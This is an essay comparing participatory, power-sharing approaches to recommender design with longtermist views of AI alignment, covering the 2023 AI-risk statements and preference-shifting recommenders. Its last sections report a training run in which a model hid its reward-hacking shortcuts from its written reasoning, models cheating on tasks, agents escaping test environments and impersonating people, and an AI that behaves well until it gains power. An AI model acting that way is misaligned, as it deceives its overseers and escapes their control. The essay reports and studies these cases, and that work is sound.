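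The teachers' complaints shaped the researchers' list of what such a tool should do. But the researchers designed the tool, invited the teachers to spend about 45 minutes evaluating it, and used it mainly to study how teachers search. This is useful research, though still close to consultation. Five years later, in *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand and colleagues wrote that teachers should be full collaborators in such a system, "if not leaders", and should help set its machine-learning objectives and measures of success. They cite no classroom system that teachers have built with researchers on those terms.

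### Can power-sharing work?

Kiva's employees share an employer and a mission, but they still disagree about what is fair. Ekstrand and colleagues expect such conflicts and suggest that participants could agree on a hierarchy of goals to settle them, provided that the designers do not impose it. But people may disagree about the hierarchy too, and then the group needs a rule for deciding, which is the problem of social choice again. Ekstrand and colleagues leave the details to each project. Participation can still reveal the conflict before an engineer resolves it by picking a weight.

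A harder practical problem is that even experienced designers find the measures difficult to interpret. Participants can judge whether a list of recommendations seems varied or appropriate, but they can't tell from one list, or even from many lists for one user, whether a system gives creators equal opportunity, because that depends on averages over a great many lists. Ekstrand and colleagues call for research on measures and reports that non-experts can use, and for tools that let communities adjust a recommender without writing code.

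Early studies suggest how this might go. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) ran four focus groups in which content creators and users of dating apps described unfair treatment and then helped to define measures of it. The teacher study gives reasons for both caution and encouragement. Several teachers trusted LITERATE's reading-level score too much, since it is based only on word and sentence length. But one teacher who had filtered for sixth grade read the start of an article and judged it too hard for a sixth-grader. Design teams need to hear from people who can spot such errors, even if those people perhaps could not have designed the formula themselves.

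Companies can also stage participation without giving up any power. Ekstrand and colleagues cite critics of "participation-washing" and of projects that hold a single workshop to get comments on something the designers have already made. In response, Ekstrand and colleagues propose keeping people involved throughout and giving them real authority. This is a good standard, and looking at who has a say over deployment makes it easy to apply. If the company can launch a system despite participants' objections, the participants are still advisers. However, the proposal doesn't give companies any reason to meet the standard.

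Scale makes all of this harder. A design team of a few dozen people can't represent the users of a global video service, let alone its creators and everyone else it affects. Ekstrand and colleagues propose to start with small systems for well-defined uses and learn from them. They expect global designs to arise from combining many local ones, and add that a market with more small and medium-sized platforms might be healthier anyway. Starting small is sensible, but it is unknown whether the lessons will carry over, because a school district and its teachers can at least meet, while the people who share a global feed may want incompatible things from it. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues also see a risk that participation will favour whoever is most vocal or has the most free time.

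Ekstrand and colleagues do least to answer the objection that a company's financial incentives can work against sharing power. They acknowledge the problem and call the tension between profit and social good one of the most immediate conflicts their proposal faces, but then describe it as an ongoing discussion. A non-profit like Kiva, or a school, may share power because doing so serves its mission. A company that earns money from viewing time could lose revenue by sharing power, because people might vote for less viewing. Better workshop methods will not change that, so for the largest commercial platforms the proposal depends on outside pressure or different owners.

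Ekstrand has since helped to organise a workshop that directly addresses platform ownership. Mitra, Mckay and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)* for SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, in Melbourne in July 2026. The subtitle refers to "resisting corporate and authoritarian capture" of the platforms through which people get information. The five organisers, including Ekstrand, argue that a few privileged people and institutions own all the major platforms, and that their own field has treated search as apolitical. They planned a day of short talks and group discussions to identify risks, imagine better systems and draft a manifesto for the field. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, also scheduled a workshop of the same name for its 2026 meeting. The SIGIR organisers welcomed people without special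 skills but chiefly addressed researchers and practitioners. A manifesto could change what researchers work on, but it would not give users more control over their feeds.

Governments can apply another kind of pressure, as the EU does with the yearly risk assessments in its Digital Services Act. In 2022 Stray and colleagues examined the draft, which covered platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. It required these platforms to check for illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and manipulation that affects, for example, public health or elections. They would have to reduce any harm they found, if necessary by changing their recommenders, and undergo yearly audits. They would also have to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders and offer at least one option without profiling. Stray and colleagues found it unclear what a "main parameter" is, since a large recommender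 has hundreds of interacting components, most of whose settings would mean nothing to a user or a regulator. They also warned that even a chronological feed might not count as an option without profiling, because it depends on whom the user follows and the EU's definition of profiling includes personal preferences and interests. They suggested requiring an option that personalises only on the basis of controls the user has set. The provisions they describe give regulators and auditors some power over platforms and give users a few choices, but neither users nor creators get a say in the objective.

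## How does this view differ from longtermist accounts of alignment?

Ekstrand and colleagues want people to have a say over recommenders because recommenders already affect them. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and many worry that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. They have another reason to care about recommenders, which might let researchers practise alignment on less dangerous systems. Vendrov and Nixon made this case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which won an Effective Altruism Forum prize for May 2019.

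### Recommenders as practice for more powerful AI

Vendrov and Nixon held that a well-aligned recommender would serve what its users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They expected this to improve people's lives directly, but their strongest argument was that the work would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Alignment researchers at the time mostly tested their ideas in simple simulated worlds. They could find out much sooner which ideas failed by testing them on a platform with millions of users.

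Recommender systems and AGI appeared to share several problems. An AGI would have to stay reliable when people tried to manipulate it, and the big platforms already face constant attacks from intelligence agencies and from companies that game search results. An AGI would also have to understand goals that people can express only in words. Someone might tell a recommender that they want to get fit or see more of their friends, and such goals are closer to real human values than anything in a simulated world.

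Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 100 million years annually on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. If alignment made that time 1 per cent better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. For AGI they borrowed two figures from 80,000 Hours, which advises effective altruists on careers. Eliminating the risk would be worth 3 billion healthy years annually, and doubling the effort spent on the problem would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. They then guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the AGI problem, and so put the reduction in risk at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. That comes to between 300,000 and 3 million healthy years annually, roughly the same as the direct benefit, although their scoring table ranks the help with AGI higher. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and they could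 imagine the true figure being 0.1 or 90 per cent instead of 1 to 10.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether recommenders do much harm and whether work on them would help with AGI. Of the four sources cited for the harm, two were news articles, one studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones. Shah was not convinced that recommenders were a major problem, or that they weren't, and argued that without a specific fault to fix, nobody can tell whether a change will do good or harm. Shah also argued that people who care most about AGI should do whatever helps most with it, and doubted that this was work on recommenders. In Shah's view, alignment is about systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which recommenders do not do.

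Vendrov and Nixon conceded the point about harm, and in October 2021 they added a note to the post calling the evidence of harm "quite weak and speculative". But they denied that their case depended on that evidence. They argued that ranking items by users' considered judgements, or letting users instruct a feed in ordinary language, should do good even if today's feeds do no harm, and should help researchers learn how people and AI can work together. Shah replied that both ideas could fail. A model trained on too few considered judgements might give high scores to dreadful posts unlike any in its training data. People who could instruct their feeds might use them to collect evidence against their opponents. The second worry looks more plausible now that Milli and colleagues have found that ranking tweets by users' stated wishes left attacks on the other side at about the same level.

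An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the more basic question of what "aligned" meant here and how to measure it. People surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in that sense the system is already aligned. Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions, so it has a reason to give people what they will pay for. One commenter proposed a minimal test, whether users are better off because the recommender exists, and doubted that YouTube's suggestions would pass. Another suggested asking small panels of citizens what the objective should be.

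Vendrov and Nixon treated the lack of a good measure of value to users as a gap in research. They believed that most companies would adopt a well-tested measure even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth, and that aligned recommenders would arrive anyway once they were practical and profitable. Their median estimate was that a small research field could make this happen three years sooner. One commenter objected that the problem was political, because the algorithms already do what their creators intend. Ekstrand and colleagues' view is closer to the commenter's. Research can solve the problem if companies lack only a good measure, but if they would lose money by using one, someone else needs power over the objective.

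### Two statements in 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A few weeks later FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, published its *Statement on AI Harms and Policy*. Ekstrand signed it as one of the five members of the conference's executive committee, and more than 250 other people signed it. The statement's examples of harm are biased or inaccurate algorithms that deny people healthcare, and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. The signatories write that researchers in their field have long anticipated such harms and know how to design, audit or resist AI systems.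 They tell policymakers, "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," and urge them to use those tools.

The signatories of the FAccT statement do not mention extinction, but this omission should not be read as a denial of the risk. VentureBeat contrasted their focus on current harms with the earlier extinction statement. Several alignment researchers signed the FAccT statement, including Hadfield-Menell, David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Zachary Kenton, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who signed the FAccT statement, agreed that present harms and uncertain future risks both need urgent attention. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer.

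The two groups differ more over whether the tools exist. An audit can show that a hospital's software underestimates some patients' needs, and a regulator can then order a fix. It is much less clear which existing tool would restrain an AI system that could outwit its auditors. The FAccT signatories do not discuss such a system.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) went further and argued that preventing extinction by AI should not be a global priority. Lazar, a philosopher, sat on the FAccT committee with Ekstrand, but the argument is not Ekstrand's. Lazar and colleagues think that people using AI recklessly or maliciously will be able to do great harm long before an AI could do it alone. They also suspect that rules against rogue AI would entrench the companies whose leaders are asking for them. Lazar and colleagues argue that if those leaders really believed that current systems or their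 immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. They assume that most signatories instead expect the danger only after some unpredictable scientific advance, and conclude that more urgent harms should come first.

The argument about urgency, unlike the one about power, depends on when dangerous AI arrives, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. Even a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Lazar and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that institutions unable to control today's AI are unlikely to control tomorrow's, so work on present harms is also preparation. Vendrov and Nixon had defended work on recommenders in much the same way.

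### Rigour and speculation

Ekstrand is also eighth of the ten authors on *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), which criticises how AI researchers support their claims. The paper argues that the field usually understands rigour as the correct use of mathematical, statistical or computational methods. It keeps this methodological rigour, with more attention to construct validity, and adds five other kinds.

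Epistemic rigour concerns the background knowledge a project relies on. Software built to detect criminality from photographs of faces rests on pseudoscience, even if its statistics are flawless. Normative rigour means being open about the values and expectations that shape the work. Conceptual rigour means defining terms such as "hallucination", which researchers use for several faults in language models. Reporting rigour concerns which results to present and how, and interpretative rigour concerns the conclusions those results can support.

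One of their examples of rigorous reporting comes from recommender systems, where researchers can average a model's performance over ratings or over users. Suppose a model correctly predicts 72 of the 90 ratings by one heavy user, and 3 of the 10 ratings by ten other users who gave one each. A paper could report the model's accuracy as 75 per cent, the share of all ratings it predicted correctly, or as about 35 per cent, its average score per user.

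Olteanu and colleagues blame the narrow idea of rigour for, among other things, overblown claims about what AI can do. They also warn that research communities can become self-referential, with their own vocabulary and founding texts. They don't mention longtermists, but the works they cite for this warning include a study of the culture of AI safety research and a letter from leaders of the US House science committee about funding for that research. In a footnote about their motives, they worry about "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings". Some alignment researchers also want higher standards, and Olteanu and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell's essay on the need for scientific rigour in AI safety.

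Their example of a doubtful inference concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One person might conclude from a high score on a benchmark of mathematical reasoning that a system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, and another that it reasons as well as a human expert. The second claim needs far more support, and by late 2026 it has that support. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in 2025, and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. When a system solves an open problem, mathematicians can check the proof, so nobody has to ask whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

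The complaint is therefore much weaker for mathematical ability, but it still applies to claims about values. Olteanu and colleagues list "value alignment" among the terms with competing definitions, and no proof can settle whether a system has the right values. A company that reports a high alignment score still has to explain what it measured and why anyone should accept the measure.

Longtermists can reply that research on systems nobody has built yet has to be hypothetical, and that by the time there is field evidence of a catastrophe, it will be too late to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point when he said that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. This argument justifies studying hypothetical cases, but not careless definitions or conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

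### Could a feed change what people want?

Recommender researchers have a speculative literature of their own, about systems that raise engagement by changing users' preferences. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system on the results of whole sequences of choices. If r₁ is the user's response to the first recommendation, r₂ the response to the second, and so on, training favours choices that raise the expected value of

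r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later responses. If γ is 0, only the next response matters, as in an ordinary recommender.

In an invented example, a user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on any nature video and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on an angry political one. Each political video the user sees raises the chance of a click on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 80 per cent. A recommender that maximises only the chance of the next click always shows nature videos. Ten of these bring an expected 5 clicks, while ten political videos would bring 7. If the discount factor γ is above about 0.52, reinforcement learning favours the political videos, although nobody set out to change the user's tastes.

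An ordinary recommender may also change tastes by accident, if it narrows its suggestions to whatever a user has been clicking on and so strengthens the habit. But it can't give up a click now to get more clicks later. In 2022 Stray and colleagues cited six simulations, built on different assumptions, in which recommenders pushed users' preferences towards polarisation. Krueger and Kasirzadeh each co-wrote one of them. Stray and colleagues thought the effect could be robust. But the programmer of a simulation decides how tastes respond to recommendations, as in the example above, so agreement among the six can't establish that real people respond the same way.

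Studies of real users have had mixed results. In an experiment on Twitter, people saw less politically extreme material in a ranked feed than in a chronological one. On YouTube, people's viewing of far-right videos between 2016 and 2019 matched their habits across the web, including on sites with no recommender. Gauthier and colleagues have since found a lasting political shift among X users who moved to the algorithmic feed, but they did not test whether training had favoured changing people's minds. There is still no firm field evidence that a recommender has learned to change people's minds.

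Training a recommender to do this well would be hard, because developers often have to use records of how people responded to an older system, and users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change. Stray and colleagues still saw promise in reinforcement learning, which could plan a sequence of lessons for a student or vary a reader's news over several weeks. Until then, developers had mostly used it to increase long-term engagement.

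Vendrov and Nixon had cited reinforcement learning in their reply to Shah, as evidence that some recommenders can carry out new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah thought that most such systems were better understood as repeating what had worked before. Repetition would be enough in the example of the videos, because a system that happened to show several political videos and got more clicks could learn to do it again without planning. A recommender could therefore change people's preferences without the deliberate planning that Shah considers central to alignment.

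### What carries over to advanced AI

The problem with proxies carries over most clearly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. As one would expect from Goodhart's law, the written reasoning became a worse guide to the model's behaviour once it affected the reward. Developers may be getting better at preventing the shortcuts themselves, since Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*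 (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The question of whose values count also applies to advanced AI. Developers who train a model on human judgements have to choose the judges and decide what to do when they disagree, however capable the model is. Lazar and colleagues want the public to decide more than the rules a very powerful AI should follow, and they ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems at all. Ekstrand and colleagues apply the same principle on a smaller scale when they say that a design group should not assume a recommender is the answer to its problem.

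Recommenders are much less useful for studying deception and resistance to correction. A typical ranking model does not describe its own behaviour to its engineers, so it cannot mislead them about it, and it cannot stop them from changing its weights or switching it off. When a harmful objective survives, it is because people at the company have kept it. AI agents, which can take actions on a computer, are different. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and impersonated people, but objects to the word "rogue" as misleadingly human.

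Vendrov and Nixon recognised that success with recommenders could create false confidence. If people came to see their feeds as transparent and beneficial, they might let AI make more important decisions. The methods that had worked on feeds might then fail on a more capable system, perhaps one that behaved well only until it had enough power to stop doing so. In that case, work on recommenders could increase the risk from AI even though it had improved them.
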